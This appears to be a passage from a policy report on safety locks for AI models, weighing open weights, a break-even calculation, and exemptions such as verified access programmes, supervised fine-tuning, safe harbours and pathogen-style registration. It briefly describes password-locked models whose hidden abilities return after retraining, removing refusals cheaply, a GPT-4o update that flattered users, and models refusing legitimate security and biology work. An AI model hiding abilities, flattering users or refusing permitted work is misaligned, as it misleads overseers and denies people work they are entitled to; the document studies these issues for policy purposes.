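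Supporters of independent scrutiny often compare open weights with open-source software, where anyone can find a flaw and help fix it. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Some of AISI's own safety research also depends on having the weights. The comparison is weaker for fixing flaws than for finding them, because an attacker will keep the uncorrected version. Researchers could also examine a model without everyone else having the same freedom, but if the developer chooses who gets access, it can exclude its harshest critics. The need for scrutiny therefore supports access for independent researchers on terms the developer does not control, rather than the same freedom for everyone.

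Competition depends mostly on being able to download a model and run it cheaply. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. A lock on virology would preserve that advantage, but a lock on all training would reduce it because businesses could no longer build specialised products on the model. The signatories of Nvidia's letter count such products among the main benefits. Competition is therefore a good reason to keep locks narrow.

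Professional judgment is a strong reason for letting accountable users modify a model, but it does not support letting anonymous users do so. A doctor in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Professionals can claim similar discretion over a model, and the refused security scans suggest that developers judge some requests badly. However, doctors can lose their licence, and patients can complain. A downloaded model works the same for someone with no licence, and the people at risk may never learn who modified it.

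Distrust of private control is harder to answer. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

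People who distrust companies may still not want everyone with a copy of a model to set its limits alone. A public body could set them instead, as regulators do for medicines. This won't satisfy people who also distrust governments, and their objection is reasonable where a government might use a lock to suppress political uses of a model. It is weaker for nerve gas recipes, because few people would trust a stranger with those either.

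### Where the comparison with repair is weak

Repair disputes are a poor guide to how much harm a modified model can do, but a useful guide to manufacturers' motives.

The owner's best argument for modifying a product, "it's mine and I accept the risk", fails when strangers bear that risk. A farmer who botches a repair mainly damages his own tractor, while someone who removes a model's safeguards to attack a hospital's network suffers none of the damage. The difference isn't absolute, since faulty scanners and modified trucks also harm people who don't own them. The argument does work for some uses of models, such as writing violent scenes for a novel.

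A bigger difference is that an unlocked model can be copied. Each modified truck needed its own device or garage visit, so the pollution grew with the number of owners who took part. One person who removes a model's lock can supply the unlocked weights to everyone else. Regulators can tolerate a few dishonest mechanics if most are honest, but a single careless or dishonest holder of unlocked weights could undo the lock for everyone.

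A manufacturer can also recall a faulty machine, although some owners will keep using it, as they did with Medtronic's pumps. A developer can withdraw a hosted model even more easily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for its larger gpt-oss model, which users download more than three million times a month. Being unable to recall a model is a reason to lock or withhold it until there is better evidence, but a temporary lock can easily become permanent if the developer has no reason to revisit it.

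The comparison with medical devices and tractors is most useful for examining commercial motives. Their manufacturers defended locks as safety measures while selling the repairs that the locks prevented others from doing. AI companies have similar interests. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that an unnamed source close to the Trump administration claims leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought one, and argues that a ban on use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition without stopping attackers. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the open letter, also has a commercial interest because it sells the processors people use to run open models.

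A company can have a selfish reason for a lock that also improves safety, so the lock's design is better evidence of whether it is justified than the company's motives are. A lock on detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is easy to defend. A lock that stops all fine-tuning needs a much better explanation, especially if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Linksys locked one part of its routers and left the rest open, and a developer that could do the same with its model but chooses a broader lock invites suspicion.

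### A break-even calculation

Putting rough numbers on the argument shows which facts matter most. Let *H* be the cost of the harm in dollars, *d* the amount by which the lock reduces its probability, and *B* the value of the legitimate uses that the lock blocks, all over the same period. Without exemptions, the lock pays if

$$dH > B$$

An exemption restores a share *a* of the blocked value. It also raises the probability of the harm by *l*, because unlocked copies may leak or an exempt user may turn out to be dishonest, and it costs *K* to run. Adding an exemption to an existing lock pays if

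$$aB > lH + K$$

The figures in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real model. If a lock guards against a $10 billion harm but blocks uses worth $100 million, it is worth having only if it cuts the probability of the harm by more than one percentage point ($100 million divided by $10 billion). An exemption that restores 80% of those uses and costs $5 million to run has a net benefit of $75 million before counting leaks, so it is worthwhile if leaks raise the probability of the harm by less than 0.75 percentage points.

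The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Lock alone pays if *d* is above | Exemption pays if *l* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.75% |
| Harm costs $1 billion | 10% | 7.5% |
| Harm costs $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| Blocked uses worth $1 billion | 10% | 7.95% |
| Blocked uses worth $10 million | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Exemption restores only 30% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Exemption costs $50 million to run | 1% | 0.3% |

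If the blocked uses have little value, the cost of running an exemption offsets most of the benefit of restoring them. An exemption for a handful of laboratories is therefore worth having only if it is cheap to run.

An exemption can also justify a lock that would not pay by itself. A lock combined with an exemption is better than no lock if

$$(d-l)H > (1-a)B + K$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $25 million, so *d* has to exceed *l* by only 0.25 percentage points. Suppose the lock cuts the probability of harm by 0.6 points. Without an exemption, it prevents $60 million of expected harm but blocks $100 million of useful work. With an exemption that adds 0.1 points of risk, it prevents $50 million of expected harm and blocks only $25 million of useful work. A developer that refuses all exemptions may therefore weaken the case for its own lock.

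The leakage figure, *l*, is the added probability of the harm itself, not of a leak, and most leaks would not end in disaster. If one leaked copy completely undoes the lock, *l* equals *d* multiplied by the probability of a leak. For a strong lock that cuts the risk by five percentage points, the exemption in the example is worthwhile only if the probability of any leak stays below 15%. If a hundred laboratories hold unlocked weights and their chances of a leak are equal and independent, each laboratory's chance must stay below about 0.16%, which few hospitals could promise. That limit would be easier to meet if the exempt users never held the unlocked weights.

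### When the lock is weak or similar models are unlocked

Suppose instead that the lock is weak and cuts the probability of harm by only 0.2 points. It prevents $20 million of expected harm but blocks $100 million of work. An exemption adds little risk here, because it cannot add back more than the 0.2 points that the lock removed. But even with an exemption that leaked nothing, the lock would prevent $20 million of expected harm and cost $25 million, so the developer should drop it.

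Current locks on downloadable models may well be in this position, but durability tests alone cannot show whether they are. Estimating *d* from the test results would also require three things for which nobody has good figures: how many people intend the harm, how many of them the extra work would stop, and whether someone else would publish an unlocked copy.

Similar unlocked models reduce *d* further. If a model were the only one of its kind, a lock on it might cut the risk by two points and prevent $200 million of expected harm. If an unlocked competitor would serve 80% of the attackers equally well, the lock prevents only $40 million of harm and no longer justifies blocking $100 million of useful work.

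Legitimate users may also be able to switch, which would reduce the value lost to the lock. If 80% of the blocked work could move to the competitor, only $20 million of value would be lost, and the lock would be worthwhile again. The result depends on which group can switch more easily. That is probably the attackers, because they do not need approval from a hospital's lawyers or a bank's purchasing department. If only half the legitimate work could move, the lock would block $50 million of value to prevent $40 million of harm, so it would not be worthwhile. Adding the exemption from the example would make it worthwhile, provided that leaks added less than 0.25 points of risk.

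### Whether to put a price on catastrophe

Many people will object to this calculation when the harm is a pandemic. Multiplying deaths by a small probability and weighing the result against a laboratory's convenience seems to miss why it is wrong to expose strangers to such a risk. They did not agree to it, most of them gain nothing from the blocked uses, and useful software cannot compensate those who die.

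This calculation is also hard to use in practice. If the harm costs $1 trillion and the other figures stay the same, the lock is worth having once it cuts the probability of harm by one in 10,000. No existing test can distinguish a reduction of that size from one a hundredth as large, so the answer would depend almost entirely on a guess.

Some published frameworks therefore set fixed limits instead of weighing harms against benefits. Tse and colleagues define certain outcomes as red lines, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one until it has been evaluated again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" of decisions to release weights, but also says that releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Such a limit is easier to enforce than a calculation, and harder for a developer to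 argue around when a competitor has just released something similar.

But the blocked uses can save lives too. If a vaccine group cannot adapt a model, some people may die of a disease that the group would have prevented, and ignoring those deaths doesn't make the decision more humane. Somebody also has to decide which models cross the line, how certain the evidence must be, and whether a model still counts as dangerous once people can download an equivalent for free. Those decisions require most of the same weighing of harms against benefits.

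A strict limit is also a reason not to rely on tamper resistance for the most dangerous models. If a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, a lock that withstands a few hundred training steps does not justify publishing the weights, and the developer should keep the model on its own servers. A lock on downloadable weights makes most sense for models that could cause serious but limited harm, and the break-even calculation is less objectionable for those models.

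## Forms an exemption can take

AI companies already exempt some users of their hosted models from certain filters after checking who they are, without handing over the weights. Exemptions for people who want to change a model are rarer. They could come from technical designs, from promises by developers, or from laws like those on security research, child abuse imagery and dangerous pathogens.

### Verified access for security teams

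Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for professionals who need more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it is for | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
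| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to security measures such as multi-factor login. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs outside proof of competence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

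Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay on at every level, and nobody may use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. A security company needs separate approval to work for clients. In the simplest arrangement, its staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished report.

Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it cannot confirm or whose main business is not defensive work. It also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A competent and honest team may therefore be rejected because of where it works or who its clients are, though it can reapply after seven days.

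Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Access can also stop for clerical reasons, such as when a company on Anthropic's developer platform gives Red Team Access to a 76th person. All the company's users then lose access until the number falls back to 75.

OpenAI has a similar scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed two levels above the default. One relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 for defensive work, and the other gave access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for jobs such as penetration testing. Buying a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The scheme began in February with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI later added levels for people willing to provide more proof.

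Companies that join must tell OpenAI about any material change to what they wrote in their application, and only their own staff may use the access. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. They must also cover third parties' claims if someone uses their login details in breach of the terms, and the liability limits in OpenAI's ordinary contract do not apply. For a small charity or hospital, this liability could be a bigger obstacle than the identity check.

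Neither company's terms include the number of applicants accepted or refused. The only counts are for Anthropic's most restricted models. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software, to about 150 new members in more than fifteen countries. *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026) reported a separate government approval for Mythos 5.

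That approval followed an order that shows how little control users have over their access. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration told Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 because of national security risks. Two weeks later it partly reversed the order and let "trusted" American organisations use the model. Customers outside that group still had no access, even if they had never misused it.

Security testers have a further complaint. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's scheme to the checks that banks run on their customers. A bank learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever stands out, but a tester's normal work looks malicious. Verification should reduce this problem because the provider knows the tester's job, though Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on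 permitted work.

### Verified access for biologists

One of OpenAI's several routes for life scientists is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form for organisations that want to use its main models for biology. Approved uses can include clinical and public health work, diagnostics, vaccines and genomics, if the institution has authorised the work and described it in the application. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation. The form also asks about protection against misuse by insiders, such as background checks and a named person who monitors access. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

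In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life sciences, for a small group of business customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among them. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserves the model for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened it in June to eligible organisations worldwide, including those without an enterprise account.

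A third programme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives select institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still blocks help with making weapons. Applicants have to ask their OpenAI account representative for a form, so a laboratory without a representative has no obvious way to apply.

Anthropic developed its biology programme with the US government. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide, described the programme as invitation-only in September, but life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. According to the guide, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an approved biologist gets fewer blocks but the same knowledge of virology.

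Anthropic sometimes exempts individual projects. When it invited applications for rare-disease research grants last summer, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might qualify for an exemption. This approach is sensible for a small group whose work is easy to describe, but it would be slow for thousands of laboratories.

All these schemes change either what a hosted model will answer or which hosted models a customer can use. Their published terms don't mention fine-tuning. The schemes are fairly safe because the provider keeps the weights, but they do little for people who need to train a model themselves.

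### Separate versions and credentials

A developer could give vetted users their own copy of a less restricted model. The hospital laboratory would like this option best because it could train the copy on its own machines. But the developer would lose the ability to end the exemption, since the file would still work even if the developer cancelled the contract. An employee could also take a copy home on a portable drive.

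A developer could also publish a single model for everyone and hide some of its abilities behind a credential. In the simplest design, vetted users get a secret password. The developer trains the model on dangerous questions with and without the password, and rewards it for answering well only when the password is present.

In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that show an ability only when given a password, to study whether testers can find hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. The ability was still in the weights, and the password only triggered its use. Anyone who has the weights can therefore retrain the model to use the ability without the password.

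The password is also hard to protect. Every copy of the model accepts the same one, so a single leak unlocks every copy, and the developer cannot change the password in copies that people have already downloaded. Putting the password check in a separate program is no better, since whoever controls the computer can delete that program.

Encryption works better, but only for weights that the developer has not published. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The developer would send the hospital encrypted weights. The processor would prove that it was running approved software, receive the key, and decrypt the weights inside the protected area. The approved software could include a training program, so the hospital could in principle fine-tune the model on patient records without sending them anywhere. The hospital would need suitable hardware,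 and the developer would have to trust that nobody could break into it.

A developer could also combine encryption with filtered training data. It would publish a model trained without virology data and give vetted laboratories an encrypted add-on containing the missing knowledge. The public model would then have no hidden virology knowledge for others to unlock, although they could still try to train it on virology themselves.

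### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is the most direct compromise between relaxed filters and handing over a file. A service for vetted users could work like this:

1. The developer verifies the customer and agrees on what the model is for.
2. The customer uploads training data, and the developer checks it for harmful material.
3. The developer trains a private copy of the model.
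4. The developer tests the copy, both on the customer's task and on dangerous requests outside it.
5. The customer uses the copy through an account. The developer monitors its use and can switch it off.

The fourth step matters most because checking the data alone is not enough. Harmless data can weaken refusals, and an attacker can disguise harmful data. Testing the finished model would catch some cases of both problems. In virology, though, the same test score may be good for the hospital and bad for the public, so the developer still has to rely on knowing the customer.

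This service would reduce the leakage that counts against an exemption in the break-even calculation, because users would not receive the unlocked weights. The main drawback for a hospital is privacy, because its records would go to the developer. The data checks would also block safety researchers who build deceptive models on purpose.

### Promises not to punish researchers

A safe harbour gives researchers no new technical access. The developer promises not to punish them for work that meets certain conditions.

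*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds of exemption. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give banned users a fair way to appeal.

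A safe harbour changes a company's terms of service directly. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers acknowledged that the copyright exemption researchers sought that year would not have done so. A safe harbour may also reassure people who were not reassured by the Register's 2024 opinion. After that opinion, Cohen wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that researchers still sometimes work in a legal grey area.

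In January 2026, HackerOne, where Cohen is chief legal officer, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and waive terms of service that would forbid the research. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls.

A company's safe harbour cannot stop a prosecutor or another copyright owner from taking legal action, and the company can usually change its policy for future work. A safe harbour also does little for research that a filter blocks, because the researcher may be safe from a lawsuit and still get no answer.

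For open weights, however, a promise could remove a real obstacle. Amazon, for example, could promise researchers and hospitals not to enforce the Ergo licence's ban on bypassing safeguards if they test the modified model, keep it private and report serious problems. People who already ignore the licence would gain nothing, so the promise would add little risk beyond the chance that an honest user loses control of a copy.

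### The exemption for security research

US copyright law has an exemption for people who study flaws in software. A researcher who meets the conditions in the Federal Register (2024) may break an access lock without applying first. If someone disputes whether the researcher met those conditions, a court decides afterwards.

The researcher must work on "a lawfully acquired device or machine", or have authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. Someone who buys a router can take it apart, but testing a company's server requires permission.

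The work must be "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research", which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. A person who breaks the lock partly to get free software, or only to add a feature, does not meet this condition.

Researchers must also work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. Testing a medical pump on a bench should qualify, but testing one attached to a patient probably would not. Eligibility does not depend on a researcher's training or employment, as it can under the permanent exception for encryption research.

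The researcher must use the findings mainly to make that class of devices, or the people who use them, safer, and the findings must not help anyone infringe copyright. A researcher who sells the flaw to a criminal group would lose protection, but the rule does not specify exactly how or when to publish a finding.

Finally, the exemption is no defence under other laws, and it leaves the separate ban on supplying tools in place.

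The Hacking Policy Council's draft exemption for AI research used almost the same wording as the security exemption. It replaced security flaws with "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs" and security with trustworthiness. It also left out correction, which the security exemption covers, and allowed only testing and investigation. The omission matters for fine-tuning. A hospital that found its diagnostic model performed worse for one ethnic group could have relied on the draft to prove the fault, but apparently not to retrain the model.

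These conditions would be a good starting point for an exemption from a safety lock because they depend on what people do rather than who they are. But a court applies them only after the fact, when it is too late to recall unlocked weights.

### Authorised testing in the UK

Testing whether an image model can make child sexual abuse material may itself be a crime if the test succeeds. UK law bans making or possessing such images and has no general exception for AI safety work. Developers therefore had reason to test indirectly or not at all.

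In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The testing would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Testers would have no legal protection under the amendment until ministers had named them and set rules for handling the images.

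An authorised tester could test a model's safeguards before release, or check whether a modified version of an open model produces illegal images. The provision would not give testers access to models that developers withhold, and it is not a general permission to alter models. This narrow scope is appropriate because very few people need to do this work, and letting individuals declare themselves good-faith researchers would give offenders an easy excuse.

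### Registration of named holders

Governments license people to hold some dangerous materials. A similar scheme for AI could let registered laboratories hold unlocked weights. The US rules on dangerous pathogens show what that would involve.

A laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register with the federal government. It names a responsible official and lists the pathogens, the rooms and the people with access. The government checks each person against federal databases. Registration lasts up to three years, and inspectors can visit. The laboratory needs approval before it sends a sample to another registered laboratory, and it must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

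Under the rules, a diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample does not have to register, provided that it reports the finding, keeps the sample secure and transfers or destroys it, normally within seven days. Without this exemption, hospitals would have to register in case a patient arrived with anthrax.

The rules for controlled drugs are similar. US researchers who use these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, store them securely, record what they receive and use, and take an inventory at least every two years. Someone must explain any difference between the records and the stock.

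Inventories are much less useful for weights than for vials, because a thief can copy a file without removing the original. For the same reason, a hospital could not prove that it had destroyed every copy after seven days. A developer could mark each laboratory's weights slightly differently to trace a leak, but the leaked copy would still work, and further training might erase the marks.

Registration could still make leaks less likely by limiting the number of holders, requiring them to keep the weights on computers without an internet connection, and making a named person responsible. It suits a few dozen laboratories with a strong need better than the thousands of companies that fine-tune models. It achieves nothing if the same weights are already on Hugging Face.

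### Duties on whoever modifies a model

The European Union's AI Act instead lets people modify general-purpose models without asking permission, but someone who changes one enough becomes the legal provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for "enough" at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

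A company above the threshold must document its changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Very few users will reach the threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Meta trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a hospital that fine-tuned the whole model would have to use about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. One pass through 100 million tokens of its own records would use one fifty-thousandth of that computing power.

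That helps the hospital, but it also helps the weapon-maker, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than the threshold. Computing power is easy to measure and is a reasonable way to tell when someone has in effect built a new model, but it is a poor measure of whether a change is dangerous. A rule aimed at safety would have to depend on what the modification does. For example, it could require anyone who distributes a modified model to test its refusals first.

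Duties can also come from how someone uses a model. A European hospital that relied on a fine-tuned model for diagnosis might have obligations under medical-device law, no matter how little training it had done.

### The forms compared

The entry on registration describes a possible scheme for weights, modelled on the rules for pathogens.

| Form | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Fine-tuning | How permission ends | Main weakness |
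|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access | Customers who pass the developer's checks | Fewer blocks, or another hosted model | Not mentioned in current terms | The developer withdraws it | Access can vanish for reasons the user can't control |
| Separate downloadable version | Vetted customers | Weights with fewer safeguards | Yes | The contract ends, but the file still works | One copy can spread |
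| Password in public weights | Anyone with the password | Hidden abilities | Yes, even without the password | It doesn't | Retraining gets around it |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Vetted customers | Training on the developer's servers | Yes, after checks | The developer switches off the model | Private data leaves the user |
| Voluntary safe harbour | Researchers who follow the stated rules | Protection from lawsuits or bans | Only if the promise covers it | The developer changes its policy | Binds only that developer |
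| Security research exemption | Anyone who meets the conditions | Breaking an access lock | Only to test or fix a security flaw | October 2027, unless renewed | Excludes other improvements |
| UK authorised testing | Testers named by ministers | Tests that could otherwise be crimes | Not its purpose | Depends on the ministers' rules | Covers only a few kinds of image |
| Registration | Named people at approved sites | Holding unlocked weights | Yes | The registration expires or the regulator revokes it | Nobody can see a copy being made |
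| EU duties | Anyone | Nothing, since no permission is needed | Yes, with duties above the threshold | Not applicable | Small changes can be dangerous |

### Where the hospital laboratory would be stopped

Suppose the laboratory first applies for OpenAI's biology access. Clinical work and diagnostics are approved uses, and a hospital can easily prove that it is a real institution. The hospital might have to appoint someone to monitor access and set up a way to report misuse within a day, but many hospitals already do something similar for patient records. The laboratory would probably be accepted, and could then ask the model what makes a new strain resistant to drugs.

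The hospital's staff could not train the model on their own results, because the terms don't offer fine-tuning. They could paste some results into each question, if the hospital's privacy rules allow it. A supervised fine-tuning service would let them train the model but make the privacy problem worse, because they would have to upload years of records at once.

The laboratory would fail to qualify for the security research exemption at an earlier step. The exemption is irrelevant to a downloaded model, which Section 1201 probably lets the laboratory fine-tune anyway. With the encrypted sequencing machine, the laboratory meets the first condition because it bought the machine, but adding local strains is not security research. It would have a better case if it had found that a tampered data file could make the machine report a harmless strain as a dangerous one. It could then break the encryption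 to investigate and fix the flaw, but still not to add strains.

Registration would let the laboratory do everything it originally wanted, on its own computers and with its own records. The laboratory would need background checks for its staff, a secure room and a developer willing to supply an unlocked copy. A large teaching hospital might manage that, but a small one might decide that the model was not worth the trouble. Even a registered laboratory could not share its working model with another hospital until that hospital had registered too.

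## Who should decide

No single body is well placed to decide who may get past a safety lock. Developers know their models best but have a financial interest in the decision. Courts are independent but slow, and the US Copyright Office has a working exemption procedure but little knowledge of AI. A better arrangement would let a regulator define the permitted work, accredited institutions vet the people who would do it, and a separate panel hear appeals.

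### Five criteria

Somebody has to choose which subjects a lock covers, define the work that qualifies for an exemption, check whether a particular laboratory does that work, and cut off access if something goes wrong. A body may do one of these jobs well and another badly. Five criteria help to compare the candidates:

1. Technical knowledge. The decider has to understand both the model and the applicant's work. An engineer who can measure how quickly a model relearns virology may not know what a hospital needs to learn about a new strain.
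2. Independence. The decider should not profit from the answer.
3. Speed. A decision that takes a year is useless in an outbreak.
4. Openness to appeal. A rejected applicant should get reasons, and a second opinion from people who did not make the first decision.
5. Accountability for both kinds of error. Letting a weapon-maker through is one error, and turning away a vaccine group is the other. The public hears about an attack but rarely about a vaccine that came late, so a decider that worries about its reputation will tend to refuse.

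The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Decider | Technical knowledge | Independence | Speed | Appeal | Accountability for both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High on the model | Low | Minutes to weeks | To the same company | Weak for blocked work |
| Copyright Office | High on copyright, low on AI | Disputed | Over a year | To the courts | Gives public reasons |
| Sector regulator | High in its own field | Fairly high | Days to years | Formal | Tends to refuse |
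| AI security institute | High on models, low on users | High from companies, lower from government | Weeks | No established route | Little, since it mostly advises |
| Review board | Depends on its members | Depends on who pays | Days to months | Can hear appeals itself | Depends on its rules |
| Courts | Low | High | Months to years | Built in | Only for cases that someone brings |
| Congress | Low, but can call experts | Open to lobbying | Years | Elections and constitutional challenges | Voters notice disasters more than delays |

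### Developers

A developer can relax a filter for one customer in minutes and restore it as quickly. It sees how people use its hosted models, and it has a lot to lose if one of them helps cause a disaster. Customers also put some pressure on it to stop blocking good work. Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks within about two months of launch, and complaints from paying biologists presumably helped bring that about.

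A company that sells fine-tuning can profit from a lock that stops customers from fine-tuning models themselves. It may also receive applications to modify its models from competitors and critics. Anthropic at first hid safeguards in Fable 5 that restricted the development of advanced language models, which is what its competitors do. Whatever the reason for such a restriction, outsiders have grounds to want someone other than the company to review it.

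The wide spread of refusal rates in Wintermute and colleagues' biology tests suggests that companies also treat similar people differently. Some variety is useful, because a biologist whom one company rejects can try another. But a hospital that has built its work around one model can't switch as easily. Variety also lets an attacker look for the most lenient company. Developers could agree on common criteria, but competitors that jointly decide whom to refuse may face antitrust challenges. A public body can write the criteria without that risk.

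The lack of an outside appeal is the easiest weakness to fix. A security team that Anthropic rejects can reapply, but only to Anthropic. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a fair appeals process for account bans, and it could cover rejected applications too.

### What the outside auditors could check

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The commitment is part of the voluntary White House accord of 29 September.

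Each company will decide how much the auditors can see. With full access to the files, an auditor could take a hundred accepted applications and a hundred rejected ones and check whether staff followed the published criteria. The auditor could also see how long applicants waited, whether similar applicants got the same answer, and whether the sales department influenced decisions. An auditor with technical staff could repeat the developer's tests of a lock before release.

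This kind of audit would not establish whether the criteria were sensible, because a company could follow a bad rule perfectly. An auditor also could not easily find out what a rejected hospital would have achieved, or what happened to open weights after people downloaded them. An auditor who sees only one company's files can't tell whether a competitor would have accepted the same applicant.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. The companies also choose their own auditors, a familiar problem in accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and AI auditors would need similar supervision.

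Amazon and Mistral are not among the six companies, so the promise does not cover Ergo or Large 4. The six do include OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, which have all published open weights.

### The Copyright Office

The Copyright Office takes evidence in public, hears both sides and explains its decisions, and people can challenge the rules in court. No AI developer's access scheme offers all of this. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed even the 2024 refusal of an exemption for AI research, because it clarified the law.

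The Register, Shira Perlmutter, said in 2024 that Congress and other agencies might be better placed than her office to act on AI research, and her recent requests to Congress do not include it. In May 2026, she asked senators to expand the permanent exceptions for security and encryption research and to add new ones for assistive reading technology and the repair of certain devices (Perlmutter, 2026, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*). She repeated the request for permanent exemptions in a December interview with Watts, giving repair, accessibility and security research as examples (Watts, 2026, *Shira Perlmutter Honored for Years of Service to IP Community*).

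The Copyright Office has about 450 full-time employees, fewer than in 1976, and most of its work has nothing to do with digital locks. Its economic research team has two economists and a statistician. It could hire AI specialists, but that would mean creating a safety regulator inside a copyright agency.

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also disputes the Office's neutrality. He argues that the Office has repeatedly favoured large entertainment companies, citing its support for the Stop Online Piracy Act, a failed bill against pirate websites. That suggests the Office might pay more attention to a lock's effect on copyright owners than to its effect on a hospital. The Office would not necessarily favour AI developers, though, since many entertainment companies are fighting them over training data.

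### The attempt to remove the Register

President Trump and Perlmutter, the Register, are in court over who controls the Copyright Office. Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May 2025 and Perlmutter two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*. He named Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official and his former defence lawyer, as acting Librarian.

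The Office had just released a draft report concluding that training AI on copyrighted works is likely to be fair use in some circumstances but not in others. Perlmutter has pointed to the timing, and some of the judges took it seriously. Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025) quotes their remark that the president "allegedly disagreed with the recommendations".

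Perlmutter sued on 22 May 2025, arguing that only a Librarian confirmed by the Senate can dismiss a Register. The government argues in the Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) that the Register is an executive officer whom the president may remove. A democratic argument for that view is that voters can hold a president responsible for what the Office does.

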